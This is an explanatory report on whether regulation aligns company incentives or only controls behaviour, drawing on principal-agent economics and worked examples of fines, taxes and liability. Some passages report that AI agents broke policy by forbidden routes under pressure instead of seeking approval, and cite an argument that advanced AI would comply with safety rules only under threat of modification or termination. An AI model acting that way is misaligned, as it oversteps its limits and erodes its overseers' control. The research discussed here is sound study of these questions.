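# Can regulation align incentives and processes, or only control behaviour?

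## What do alignment, control and regulation mean here?

Regulation is sustained, deliberate influence by a public authority on the conduct of others, through rules, prices, liability, disclosure or duties to manage risk. Governments regulate banks, drug makers, power stations and, more recently, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). People who write about AI governance disagree about whether a good law aligns a company with the public interest or only restrains what it does, leaving its motives unchanged. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about the word "alignment", which economists, managers and AI researchers use differently.

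Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful AI system to test it for dangerous abilities before release. A company runs the tests, files the results and delays a launch when a test finds a dangerous ability. This conduct alone does not show whether the law has aligned the company or only controlled its behaviour, because the company could be complying for different reasons. An inspector may be on site, or the fine for skipping the tests may exceed the cost of running them. The law may have pushed the company to hire a testing team whose reports now reach the people who decide on launches. Or the managers may have wanted to test all along, and would have done so without the law.

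### Regulation and control

The definition of regulation above covers more than commands backed by penalties. It includes Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but sets no fines or criminal penalties for private companies (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). It also includes, as a borderline case, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the government steered drug companies by contract, without compelling them, by paying them billions in advance on condition that they met milestones and performance targets.

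Control means making an actor behave as required, whatever it wants, by limiting its options, monitoring it or penalising departures. For example, a speed limiter stops a lorry from exceeding a set speed even if the driver wants to go faster. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) makes a similar distinction within organisations between mechanisms that motivate effort and mechanisms that constrain and monitor, which managers add to reduce risk.

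AI researchers also use "control" to mean that people remain in charge of a system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment with the developer as sufficient for control in this sense but not necessary, since safety measures might also keep an unaligned system under control. This report uses "control" for the means (limits, monitoring and penalties) rather than the result.

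### Three senses of alignment

All three senses involve a principal, the party that wants something done, and an agent, the party whose actions decide whether it is done.

*Incentive alignment* means arranging payoffs so that the action best for the agent is also the one the principal wants. The agent's preferences don't change. For example, a deposit on glass bottles gives customers a reason to return them even if they don't care about litter.

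*Value alignment* means that the agent wants what the principal wants, and acts accordingly without reward or penalty. For example, a hiker might carry an empty bottle down from a deserted hill even though there is no deposit on the bottle.

An organisation has *process alignment* when its routines for deciding, testing and reporting lead it to notice and serve the aim in question. In a bottling plant with this property, for example, a worker who finds a glass splinter can stop the line, and the manager hears about it the same day.

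Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use "alignment" for the agent's preferences alone. They call the rewards and permissions that a designer builds around those preferences the mechanism. The agent's total payoff is *u* + *R*, where *u* is its own preference and *R* is whatever the designer adds or takes away. In their simplest setting, the designer wants an action *a* to match the state of the world *θ*, but the agent wants to overshoot by a bias *b*, so *u* = −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

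Put *θ* at 10 and *b* at 3. Left alone, the agent chooses 13. If training brings *b* down to zero, it chooses 10, and this is value alignment. A charge of 6 for each unit of *a* also brings it to 10. That is incentive alignment, and the agent goes back to 13 on the day the charge ends. A ban on everything above 10 produces 10 once more, by control. Now let the world change, so that the right action is 20. The agent with no bias chooses 20. So does the agent that pays the charge, because a charge of 2*b* per unit cancels the bias at every value of *θ*. The agent under the ban stays at 10, which is now badly wrong. (The charge has its own weakness, which is that whoever sets it must know *b*.)

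In the same model, the distinction between incentives and control can be slight. Bergemann and colleagues allow *R* to fall to minus infinity for a forbidden action, so a ban is a penalty so large that nobody would accept it. A fine is also a means of control, and it aligns incentives if it is large and likely enough to make compliance the company's best choice. If the company would rather pay the fine and carry on, the fine has neither controlled its behaviour nor aligned its incentives.

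Another difficulty is that a company is not a person. In *Theory of the Firm*, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe a company as a legal fiction in which people with conflicting objectives reach an equilibrium through contracts, and they consider it an error to treat organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". If they are right, "the company wants" is shorthand, and value alignment would have to mean that the people who make the company's decisions share the public aim, perhaps because its founding documents commit them to it. The objection does not apply to process alignment, because organisations clearly have routines.

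### Where the word came from

The modern business usage grew out of the same 1976 article. Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to that agent. The principal can limit "divergences from his interest" through incentives and monitoring, which incur what they call agency costs. The aim is for the agent to behave "as if" maximising the principal's welfare, but the agent's own objectives need not change. Jensen and Meckling's footnote on monitoring lists pay policy among the ways to "control" an agent, along with budget restrictions and operating rules. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) traces Jensen's work back to the idea that individuals pursue their own objectives, so organisations must manage the resulting conflicts. Later writers on corporate governance wrote instead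 of aligning managers' interests with those of shareholders, commonly by paying managers in shares.

Management writing uses two related terms. "Goal congruence", from management accounting, is another name for incentive alignment. It describes budgets and rewards under which managers who pursue their own goals also serve the organisation's. "Strategic alignment" usually means that a firm's structure or information technology fits its business strategy. It has little to do with motives, since a firm full of willing people can still lack it if departments work to incompatible plans. Of the three senses used here, it is closest to process alignment.

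The sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt also wrote about alignment, in a 1976 article that described misalignment between what people do and what their culture expects. The linguist Mark Liberman, who discusses the article in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, thinks AI researchers now use the word in exactly this sense, but the match is looser. Stokes and Hewitt's "aligning actions" are mostly talk, such as apologies, disclaimers and excuses, which restore the appearance of fit after someone breaks a norm. An apology can do this without changing what the person does next, which matters for regulation because a company's compliance report might do the same.

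The word "alignment" spread fast in research writing generally. For Language Log's *Alignment*, Liberman counted how often it appeared in Google's research results and compared it with the word "results" to account for the growth of the whole collection. "Results" was about ten times as common as "alignment" in 1970–74, but "alignment" was more common by 2010–14. The counts include every meaning of the word, including the alignment of wheels and of gene sequences, so they show that it became fashionable but provide little evidence about any one idea.

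AI researchers adopted the term "alignment" around 2014. In November of that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Of myths and moonshine*. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes his worry that a machine's utility function, the measure it tries to maximise, may not be "perfectly aligned" with human values. It is unclear who named the field. In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, recalls that Russell suggested the term to the group. Another participant asked Russell, who denied coining it. The institute's participant says it left "value" out of the name so that people would not mistake getting a machine to learn values for the whole alignment problem. The same participant finds "value alignment" confusing because it can suggest that humans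 and machines each have values and that the task is to bring the two together.

Russell used "value alignment" in a more modest sense, in which the agent should adopt the principal's aim as its own without having to share the principal's tastes. In an essay for Edge, he imagines a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee. The robot learns that the owner wants coffee and acts on that, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell also found that readers took "values" to mean moral principles, when he meant anything a person might prefer, including pizza. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he proposed speaking of preferences instead.

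The field still has not settled on one meaning of alignment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines misalignment as a propensity: an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the many definitions in use are not all compatible. It reports that much research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have. These two definitions differ in the same way as alignment and control. A dangerous system that is perfectly contained behaves as intended and so meets the working definition, but it is still misaligned under the 2025 definition.

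The word has come back to policy from there and from economics. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents regulation as a way to align private incentives with public objectives, so long as design and enforcement remain proportionate. Prabhakar and colleagues make "incentive alignment" the eleventh of 25 criteria for judging national AI policies. An evaluator checks whether procurement, grants, liability or access to markets reward compliance and responsible development, and gives a score from 1 to 5. The score depends on what official documents provide, not on outcomes, so a country can get the top score before any company has changed its conduct.

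### How writers slide between senses

The word "alignment" has many origins, which makes it easy to use imprecisely. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) lists "values", "goals" and "incentives" as interchangeable names for a system's objectives, and later equates competing incentives with "misaligned values". But LaCroix also notes that a principal who has the same information as the agent can, in theory, write a contract that gets good service from an agent with different goals. Such a contract aligns their incentives without aligning their values, which can't be described if the two words are synonyms.

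*The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) begins with the question of whether a future AI will share human values. O'Reilly then compares corporations to slow AIs told to maximise profit, and blames stock options for giving executives the same objective as the corporations they should restrain. But stock options are corporate governance's standard device for alignment, and O'Reilly's complaint is that they did align executives with shareholders. The proposed remedies include new corporate objectives, which concern values, as well as registration, disclosure and audits, which a company can comply with without changing its objectives.

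A third case concerns process. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) calls regulation a "value translation layer" that turns democratic principles into requirements such as impact assessments, public registers of AI systems and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The paper argues that these requirements do more than constrain developers, because they embed public values in the technology. They may do so, but each is a duty to carry out a procedure, and a company can comply without letting the findings affect its decisions. Whether the values shape the technology is a question about process alignment, and it cannot be settled from the wording of the duty.

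### Two positions

Some writers deliberately use "alignment" to describe incentives, and argue for doing so. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares two cities. One has no property rights or traffic rules, and a policeman must supervise every dealing. In the other, clear rules make cooperation more worthwhile than conflict, and most dealings need no supervisor. Chai argues that institutions change the consequences of people's choices without changing their preferences. With property rights, people are still as greedy, but theft becomes less worthwhile than trade, so the self-interested choice is also the socially desired one. Chai applies this to the components inside an AI system. *Institutional AI* (2026) extends the idea to populations of AI agents, with rules that make compliance each agent's best response "regardless of internal preferences".

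This view is attractive because it does not require a regulator to look inside the agent, and a regulator cannot read a chief executive's mind. The second city still depends on detection, though to a lesser extent, because theft is less rewarding than trade only if somebody is likely to notice it. Chai therefore claims too much in saying that the incentives persist even when no one is watching. Chai's own account keeps policemen for novel situations and for times when norms break down.

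The opposing view is that all this is still external restraint, because the actor's aims have not changed. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this argument about advanced AI systems that reason about their situation. Such a system would treat human safety requirements as constraints imposed by others, and would comply under threat of modification or termination. The arrangement lasts only if the designers permanently keep an advantage over the system in information and physical power. Much the same reasoning applies to companies. A regulator usually knows less about a product than the firm that makes it, and the firm can lobby, relocate or wait for a friendlier government. Any of these can weaken the threat of enforcement, and with it any compliance that depends on that threat.

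Supporters of the first position can reply that if the public wants safe products, it has what it wants once the products are safe, whatever the managers privately think. They can add that changing motives is slow and hard to verify. Both sides accept that incentives leave preferences unchanged, so whether to call the result "alignment" is partly a choice of words. They still disagree about how far good conduct extends to situations the incentives don't cover, which is a factual question that evidence can help answer.

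### Three tests

The later sections put three questions to each instrument of regulation.

*Unmeasured conduct* is anything the actor does that the principal can neither observe nor reward directly. The law in the opening case may measure how many tests a company runs, but it can hardly measure how hard the testers looked.

Enforcement may lapse because a court suspends the law or the agency loses its inspectors. The company then either continues testing or stops.

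A company may face a case that the law does not cover. For example, if the law lists certain dangers and an engineer finds one that is not on the list, the company can investigate it or note that no rule applies.

If each arrangement worked purely as defined, the answers would run as follows.

| | Where nobody measures | When enforcement lapses | In an unforeseen case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The actor follows its own aim | It returns to its own aim once it notices | It follows its own aim |
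| Incentive alignment | It does the wanted act only if its payoff still depends on the result | It returns to its own aim when the payoff goes | It does the wanted act if the payoff attaches to outcomes and not to listed acts |
| Process alignment | It does the wanted act where its routines pick the matter up | It carries on until somebody cuts the routine | It does the wanted act if its routines look for new hazards |
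| Value alignment | It does the wanted act | It does the wanted act | It does the wanted act, as far as it understands the aim |

The tests are informative only when the actor has to give something up to do what is wanted. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents could complete tasks by permitted or forbidden routes. The experimenters increased the pressure to break the policy by making one of the permitted routes less and less attractive. Agents under no institution broke the policy in none of the runs at the lowest pressure and in 20.8% at the highest, although they could still have asked for approval. They would have seemed well aligned to anyone who saw only the low-pressure runs.

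Real companies will also pass for reasons the table doesn't list. A firm that keeps testing after the inspectors have gone may share the law's purpose, but it may also have a large customer that insists on the results or a laboratory it has already paid for.

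## What does it take to align an agent's incentives?

Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on its behalf when their aims differ. *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, the slides for Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), lists two difficulties: the agent's preferences are not aligned with the principal's, and the principal measures performance imperfectly. Either one alone is easy to deal with, because an agent who wants what the principal wants needs no reward, and a principal who can prove what the agent did can pay for exactly that. When both are present, aligning incentives has a cost, which can be high enough that a sensible principal settles for less than full alignment.

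### A test that the firm would skip

An invented example, which later sections reuse, shows the problem. A firm can run a safety test on a new product for $4m. The test cuts the chance of an accident that would do $100m of damage from 10% to 2%. It therefore saves society an expected $8m (8% of $100m), twice what it costs.

But only $20m of the damage would fall on the firm, and the rest on customers and neighbours. The test is worth 8% of $20m, or $1.6m, to the firm, so a firm that counts only its own money is $2.4m better off skipping it.

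Now a law makes the test compulsory. Inspectors visit one firm in ten, can tell for certain whether it ran the test, and fine it if it did not. A fine of $20m adds $2m to the expected cost of skipping the test, which is less than the $2.4m the firm saves. A fine of $24m adds $2.4m, which leaves the firm indifferent, and economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. The firm therefore tests if the fine is at least $24m. If the agency can afford only half as many inspections, the fine has to be at least $48m.

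This law is a command, but it affects the firm's decision in the same way as a price. If inspectors caught every untested product, a tax of $2.4m on each would have the same effect. So would a subsidy of $2.4m for each test, though taxpayers would then bear the cost. The firm tests for the same reason under the fine as under the tax, so if the tax aligns its incentives, the fine does too, rather than merely controlling its behaviour. Legally, a fine condemns skipping the test, whereas a tax permits it at a price. That difference matters to people who care about obeying the law, but the firm in this example considers only money.

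The $24m fine counts as both control and incentive alignment, so the distinction between the two is not the same as the distinction between commands and prices. Control without any incentive is rarer. For example, an official might keep the product in a locked warehouse, run the test and then release it, leaving the firm no decision to make.

### When the principal sees only results

The inspectors in the example could tell whether the firm had run the test. Often nobody outside a firm can see what it did, so the principal has to judge the agent by results that depend partly on luck. Economists call this problem hidden action. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses a version of the hidden-action model that takes only a few lines.

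The agent chooses a level of effort, *e*. The word stands for any costly choice that the principal can't see, such as care, attention or thoroughness, and it costs the agent *C*(*e*). The principal sees only a signal, *x*, which equals *e* plus random noise with variance *σ*². The principal then pays *αx* + *β*, where *β* is a fixed sum and *α* is the strength of the incentive. If *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk, the whole arrangement is worth this much to the agent:

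*αe* + *β* − *C*(*e*) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

The last term is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to make its pay certain. It grows with the square of *α*, so doubling the strength of the incentive quadruples the premium.

The principal faces two constraints. The incentive constraint is that the agent will choose whatever effort is best for the agent, which means working until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, or *α* = *C*′(*e*). The participation constraint is that the offer must be at least as good as the agent's best alternative. The principal sets the fixed sum *β* to satisfy the participation constraint. This sum has no effect on effort and only divides the gains between the two parties.

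For a regulated firm, the alternative is usually to leave the market. In the safety-test example, the law raises the firm's expected costs from $2m (10% of $20m) to $4.4m (the test, plus 2% of $20m). A firm that earns $3m before these costs would stay in business without the law but close under it.

Risk can make full alignment too expensive to be worthwhile, as another invented example shows. Let effort be worth $100*e* to the principal and cost the agent $50*e*². The best level is *e* = 1, which leaves a gain of $50 to share. Suppose the agent's pay rises by a fraction *s* of the value of effort, and the risk premium is $50*s*². If *s* is 1, the agent's incentives fully match the principal's interest and the agent supplies the ideal effort, but the $50 premium uses up the gain. If *s* is ½, effort falls to ½. It is then worth $50 and costs $12.50, the premium is another $12.50, and $25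 remains. With this much noise, no other fraction leaves more, so the principal does best by aligning the agent's incentives only halfway.

In general, the best incentive is weaker when the signal is noisier and when the agent is more averse to risk or responds less to pay. An agent who doesn't mind risk can have the full incentive at no extra cost. Holmström's slides give a rental agreement as the solution for this case, in which the agent pays a fixed sum up front and keeps everything the effort produces, like a driver who rents a taxi and keeps the fares.

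A rental agreement works only if the agent can pay the rent. Suppose the firm in the safety-test example cannot, and the regulator has no inspectors, so it learns only whether an accident occurred. That is a poor signal of whether the firm tested, because a firm that skips the test still has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident. The regulator could promise a bonus for an accident-free record. Testing raises the firm's chance of collecting it from 90% to 98%, so 8% of the bonus must cover the $2.4m that the firm would lose by testing, which means the bonus has to be $30m. A firm that tests then expects to collect $29.4m, far more than the $2.4m it loses by testing.

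The regulator can recover the other $27m from a rich firm by charging it for admission to the scheme. A firm that doesn't have $27m keeps the money, and economists call what it keeps a limited-liability rent. A $30m penalty after an accident would provide the same incentive without any payment from the public, but only if the firm still has $30m to pay. Liability works on this principle. The $24m fine also depends on what the firm can pay. If the firm can pay no more than $20m, the expected fine is only $2m, and the regulator has to inspect 12% of firms instead of 10% to get the test run.

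Better signals reduce all these costs. In 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell separately published the central result, that an optimal contract links pay to every outcome that could carry information about what the agent did (Nobel Prize, 2016). VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that less uncertainty about the agent's act means a smaller risk premium. When the oil price rises, nearly every oil company does well, so an oil executive's bonus should depend on how the company did compared with its rivals. Many real bonuses don't make this comparison, which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001, cited by VoxEU) attribute to poor governance at companies with scattered shareholders. A safety regulator should likewise look beyond accidents, which are so rare that one firm's record contains little information about its care. Near misses, inspection reports and the records of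 similar firms can add a good deal.

### The three agency costs

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of an agency relationship into three parts. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent. *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to ensure compensation for the principal if the agent behaves badly. The *residual loss* is the harm the principal still suffers because the agent's decisions diverge from the principal's interests, even after both have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile.

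Without a regulator, the agency cost in the safety-test example is entirely residual loss. It is $4m per firm, because society forgoes an $8m saving that would have cost $4m. If inspections cost $1m each, inspecting one firm in ten costs an average of $100,000 per firm and, when backed by a $24m fine, eliminates the residual loss. A firm might also bond itself by paying an outside laboratory to certify the test, or by placing a deposit that it forfeits if inspectors find that it never ran one. It would do so if it gained something in return, such as fewer inspections or customers who pay more for a certified product.

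Aligning an agent's incentives is rarely cheap. Jensen and Meckling hold that it is generally impossible to get ideal decisions out of an agent at zero cost, so the principal and the agent both stop spending on alignment while some divergence remains. They describe a manager's failure to maximise the value of a firm as "perfectly consistent with efficiency". By the same reasoning, a firm's departure from the public interest in some respect does not prove that the regulation was badly designed, since eliminating the remaining divergence might cost more than it would save.

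Jensen and Meckling also find agency costs at every level of an organisation. A manager needs the cooperation of divisional heads, who can also divert resources to their own ends because the manager cannot control them perfectly. The $24m fine falls on the firm, but salaried engineers run the test. For the fine to change what the engineers do, the managers must first solve their own agency problem. Jensen and Meckling's definition also requires a contract that a regulated firm has not signed with the state, so treating the state as the firm's principal needs a separate defence.

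### Paying for what can be counted

So far the agent has had only one task, but most jobs have several, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

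Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports the opponents under certain conditions. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The best bonus for test scores is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more on higher-order thinking. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose that an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on higher-order thinking, and that an hour on higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as an hour on basic skills. The expression is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If doing more of one kind of teaching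 makes the other easier, so that *C*₁₂ is negative, the best bonus is larger than it would be if basic skills were the only task.

Their most extreme result concerns a building contractor. Punctuality is easy to measure, while courtesy, attention to detail and good advice are not, and a job done with none of these is worthless to the homeowner. The contractor finds an hour on any task equally tiring. If the contract rewards punctuality even slightly, the contractor therefore puts every hour into it. If the contract pays a fixed sum, the contractor has no reason to favour one task over another, and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. A fixed payment is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so this argument for weak incentives is separate from the one about risk premiums.

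Holmström and Milgrom's proof assumes that people take some pleasure in work and will do a certain amount of it without any incentive. This is plausible for teachers and builders, but less so for a company, which pays for every hour of safety work. If a firm would do no unmeasured work anyway, a strong reward for measured work can't displace any, so weakening the reward wouldn't help.

The firm in the safety-test example lies between these cases, because it bears a fifth of the damage itself. Suppose its engineers know of a $100,000 precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. This saves the firm $200,000 in expectation, so it takes the precaution without any law. The law becomes a danger when it requires so many countable tests that the engineers no longer have time for the precaution. How much useful work a measured duty displaces depends on how much the firm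 was already doing voluntarily, which a regulator may find hard to discover.

Price regulators face the same conflict. In their 1993 book *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analyse a monopolist that can cut its costs by lowering quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, sets out their answer. If customers can judge quality before they buy, sales reflect it, so the regulator can reward both sales and cost-cutting. If customers discover quality only after buying, and the manager cares mainly about current payoffs, a strong incentive to cut costs leads to a cheap, low-quality product. A regulator who cares a lot about quality should then weaken the incentive and reimburse more of the firm's costs. Safety is usually a quality that buyers discover only after buying,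 if at all.

Besides weakening the reward, Holmström and Milgrom consider removing the alternatives that compete for the agent's time. "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", they write, and they expect employers to rely on constraints most where performance is hardest to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission make personal calls in working hours, because the salesperson already loses income by wasting time, but forbids a bureaucrat on a fixed salary to do the same. On this account, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a sensible response to poor measurement. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to replace control with incentives, because the theory of incentives itself supports control, in the sense of limiting an agent's options, for the work that is hardest to measure.

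A third possibility is to give different kinds of task to different people. In another of Holmström and Milgrom's models, the employer gives one person the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and a second person the rest, with weaker rewards. A firm could likewise give the countable tests to one team and the open-ended search for hazards to another, so that no bonus draws the second team away from its task. Holmström and Milgrom warn that many tasks can't be split this way. A worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, because speed and care are both part of making the same object.

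Holmström and Milgrom offer some evidence from business. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Both facts fit the theory but don't strictly test it, since Holmström and Milgrom use them as illustrations and give two different explanations of the sales-force result. According to Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*, Holmström later concluded from this line of work that pay for performance is more suited to stable industries and to jobs where success is easy to quantify.

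### What the firm knows and the regulator doesn't

The regulator could set the correct fine of $24m only because it knew that the test cost $4m. For a firm whose test costs $6m, the fine must reach $44m. If the test costs $9m, a sensible regulator would exempt the firm, because the test saves society only $8m. But once the regulator grants such exemptions, every firm has a reason to report that its test costs $9m. Economists call this a problem of hidden information, meaning that the agent knows something relevant before the two parties begin to deal with each other.

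*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) gave the modern treatment of this problem. In the model, the regulator asks the firm to report its costs, then sets the price and a subsidy based on the report. The regulator wants to maximise a weighted sum of the consumers' gains and the firm's profit. The rules must ensure that the firm doesn't make a loss and has no reason to misreport its costs.

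A regulator that didn't care who got the money could completely align a firm's incentives with society's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a scheme, proposed by Loeb and Magat in 1979, in which the regulator knows demand but not costs and in effect gives the firm the entire social gain from production. The firm then chooses the price that is best for society, because that price also maximizes its own gain, but consumers get none of that gain. Governments care about how gains are shared, and the taxes that finance subsidies do damage of their own, so governments don't want to align firms this way.

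Baron and Myerson took the firm's costs as given. In 1986 Laffont and Tirole modelled a firm whose managers can reduce costs through effort that the regulator can't see, which combines hidden information with hidden action. The regulator in their model observes the final cost of a project, but can't tell whether a low cost is due to hard work or an easy job.

A second invented example illustrates their solution. A government wants a sea wall, and only one builder can supply it. If the builder's managers make no effort to cut costs, the wall costs $20m if the builder has good methods and $22m if it has poor ones. The two are equally likely, and only the builder knows which is true. The managers can save $4m by working hard, for which they would want $2m in compensation, or $2m by working less hard, for which they would want $0.5m.

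If the government reimbursed all costs, the managers would have no reason to economise, and it would pay $20m or $22m for the wall. It could instead pay a fixed price, but that would have to be $20m, because a high-cost builder spends $18m even after working hard and wants $2m for the effort. A low-cost builder would spend $16m, take $2m for the effort and keep another $2m as pure profit.

The third option is to let the builder choose between two contracts. The first pays a fixed $19m. The second pays $20.5m if the wall costs $20m, plus half of any cost above $20m or minus half of any saving below it. A high-cost builder would lose $1m under the fixed price, so it takes the second contract, does the lighter work and breaks even. A low-cost builder makes $1m under either contract, and a slightly higher fixed price would make it prefer the first.

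| Arrangement | Payment to a low-cost builder | Payment to a high-cost builder | Average payment | Low-cost builder's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All costs reimbursed | $20m | $22m | $21m | $0 |
| Fixed price for everyone | $20m | $20m | $20m | $2m |
| Choice of two contracts | $19m | $20.5m | $19.75m | $1m |

The menu is the cheapest for the government, but it has two imperfections. The high-cost builder economises less than is ideal, and the low-cost builder keeps $1m. Economists call this $1m an information rent, because the builder earns it only by knowing something the government does not. If the government strengthened the high-cost builder's incentive to economise, that contract would become more tempting to a low-cost builder, and the government would have to pay a larger rent to keep the low-cost builder on the fixed price.

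Laffont and Tirole's general result has the same form with any number of types. The most efficient firm gets a fixed price and supplies ideal effort. Every other firm gets part of its costs back and supplies less than ideal effort. All firms except the least efficient earn a rent. The scheme doesn't depend on honesty, because each producer picks the right contract "purely out of self-interest", in the words of the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*.

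The theory appeared while governments were changing how they regulated monopolies. Under the older rate-of-return regulation, a firm could raise its prices when its costs rose, so it had little reason to keep them down. Under a price cap, the firm keeps what it saves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies which found that telephone companies under price caps charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than those under cost-based regulation. The theory predicts this pattern, since strong incentives bring both lower costs and larger rents. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the Academy explains, efficient firms prefer price caps, so some of the difference may come from which firms were under them.

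A full menu would also be complicated, and the regulator would need to know roughly how costs vary among firms. A simpler menu may be good enough. In 2003 Rogerson showed that, under particular assumptions about effort and the spread of costs, a choice between just two contracts (a fixed price or full reimbursement) captures at least three quarters of the social gain from the ideal menu. Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated in 2002 that a choice of this kind would significantly improve French public transport. Some American regulators have offered such a choice. Even without a formal menu, a firm that expects low costs will lobby for a price cap, and negotiation can produce a similar result.

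The main practical obstacle is that few regulators can pay the firms they regulate, or tax them at will, when those firms sell directly to the public. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) rework Baron and Myerson's problem without such transfers. They find conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap, and others under which the cap should be low enough to drive firms with the highest costs out of the market. Price-cap regulation can therefore be the best policy for a regulator with few powers, even if it is also a crude version of a better scheme.

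How much of a firm's private knowledge a regulator can use also depends on the industry. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) considers a firm that knows more than the regulator about what customers will buy. If the cost of each additional unit rises with output, the regulator can get the firm to use this knowledge entirely in the public interest. If that cost falls with output, the regulator gets no benefit from the firm's knowledge, and the best it can do is set a single price regardless of demand.

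Two further assumptions make the menu look easier than it is. In Laffont and Tirole's basic model, the regulator sees final costs exactly, but real firms can pad them. An American appeals board for defence contracts once awarded the government a price reduction of $54,235 because McDonnell-Douglas had not disclosed the manufacturing hours it had recorded. The regulator in the model also keeps promises. In practice, if a firm invests in a cheaper method, the regulator will be tempted to tighten the price cap afterwards and take the savings. A firm that expects this may not invest, so a promise of future reward aligns its incentives only as far as it believes a later regulator will honour the promise.

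### Preferences stay as they were

All these models take the agent's preferences, including any dislike of effort and risk, as given. Holmström and Milgrom mention the case in which the agent shares the principal's objective, where the best reward is zero because there is nothing to correct. They don't ask how an agent might come to share that objective. Principal-agent theory can therefore explain how to achieve incentive alignment and what it costs, but not how to produce value alignment.

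This division of labour, in which economists handle incentives and leave motives to others, is harmless only if incentives don't change motives, which some experiments call into question. Suppose that the managers in the safety-test example care about their neighbours, and would give up $1m of the firm's money to have the test run. That $1m and the firm's own saving of $1.6m leave $1.4m for the fine to cover, so at the same rate of inspection a fine of $14m is enough. Now suppose that once there is a fine, the managers start to see accidents as the inspectors' business and no longer care about the neighbours. The $14m fine is then $10m too small, and the firm skips the test.

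## Do taxes, fines and liability align a company's incentives?

The strongest argument that law can align a company starts with one that has no public spirit. If the company has to pay for all the harm it does to other people, it will weigh that harm against the cost of preventing it, as someone who cared about everyone's interests would. A government can make the company pay through taxes, fines or court-awarded damages.

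### Making the firm pay for the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments should tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to third parties. The safety test in the earlier example costs $4m and cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 10% to 2%. Other people would bear $80m of the damage, so the expected harm to them is $8m without the test and $1.6m with it. If the government taxes the firm by these amounts, testing saves it $6.4m in tax and $1.6m in its own expected losses. The total saving of $8m is more than the test costs, so the firm runs it.

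A tax of $2.4m on untested products would have been enough for this firm, but with the larger tax the regulator doesn't need to know what the test costs. Firms run the test whenever it costs them less than $8m, which is also when society gains from it. A firm whose test costs $9m pays the tax instead, and the regulator should accept that. The regulator grants no exemptions, so firms have no reason to exaggerate their costs.

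In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to offences that the authorities often miss. In its simplest form, his rule is that the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. Skipping the test adds $6.4m to the expected harm to others, so if inspectors visit one firm in ten, the fine should be $64m. A firm that skips the test then expects to pay $6.4m, the same as under the tax.

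The tax and the fine both depend on an official who can tell whether the firm ran the test, but strict liability does not. A strictly liable firm pays for the damage it causes whether or not it was careless, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Strict liability raises the firm's loss from an accident from $20m to $100m, which makes the test worth 8% of $100m, or $8m, to the firm.

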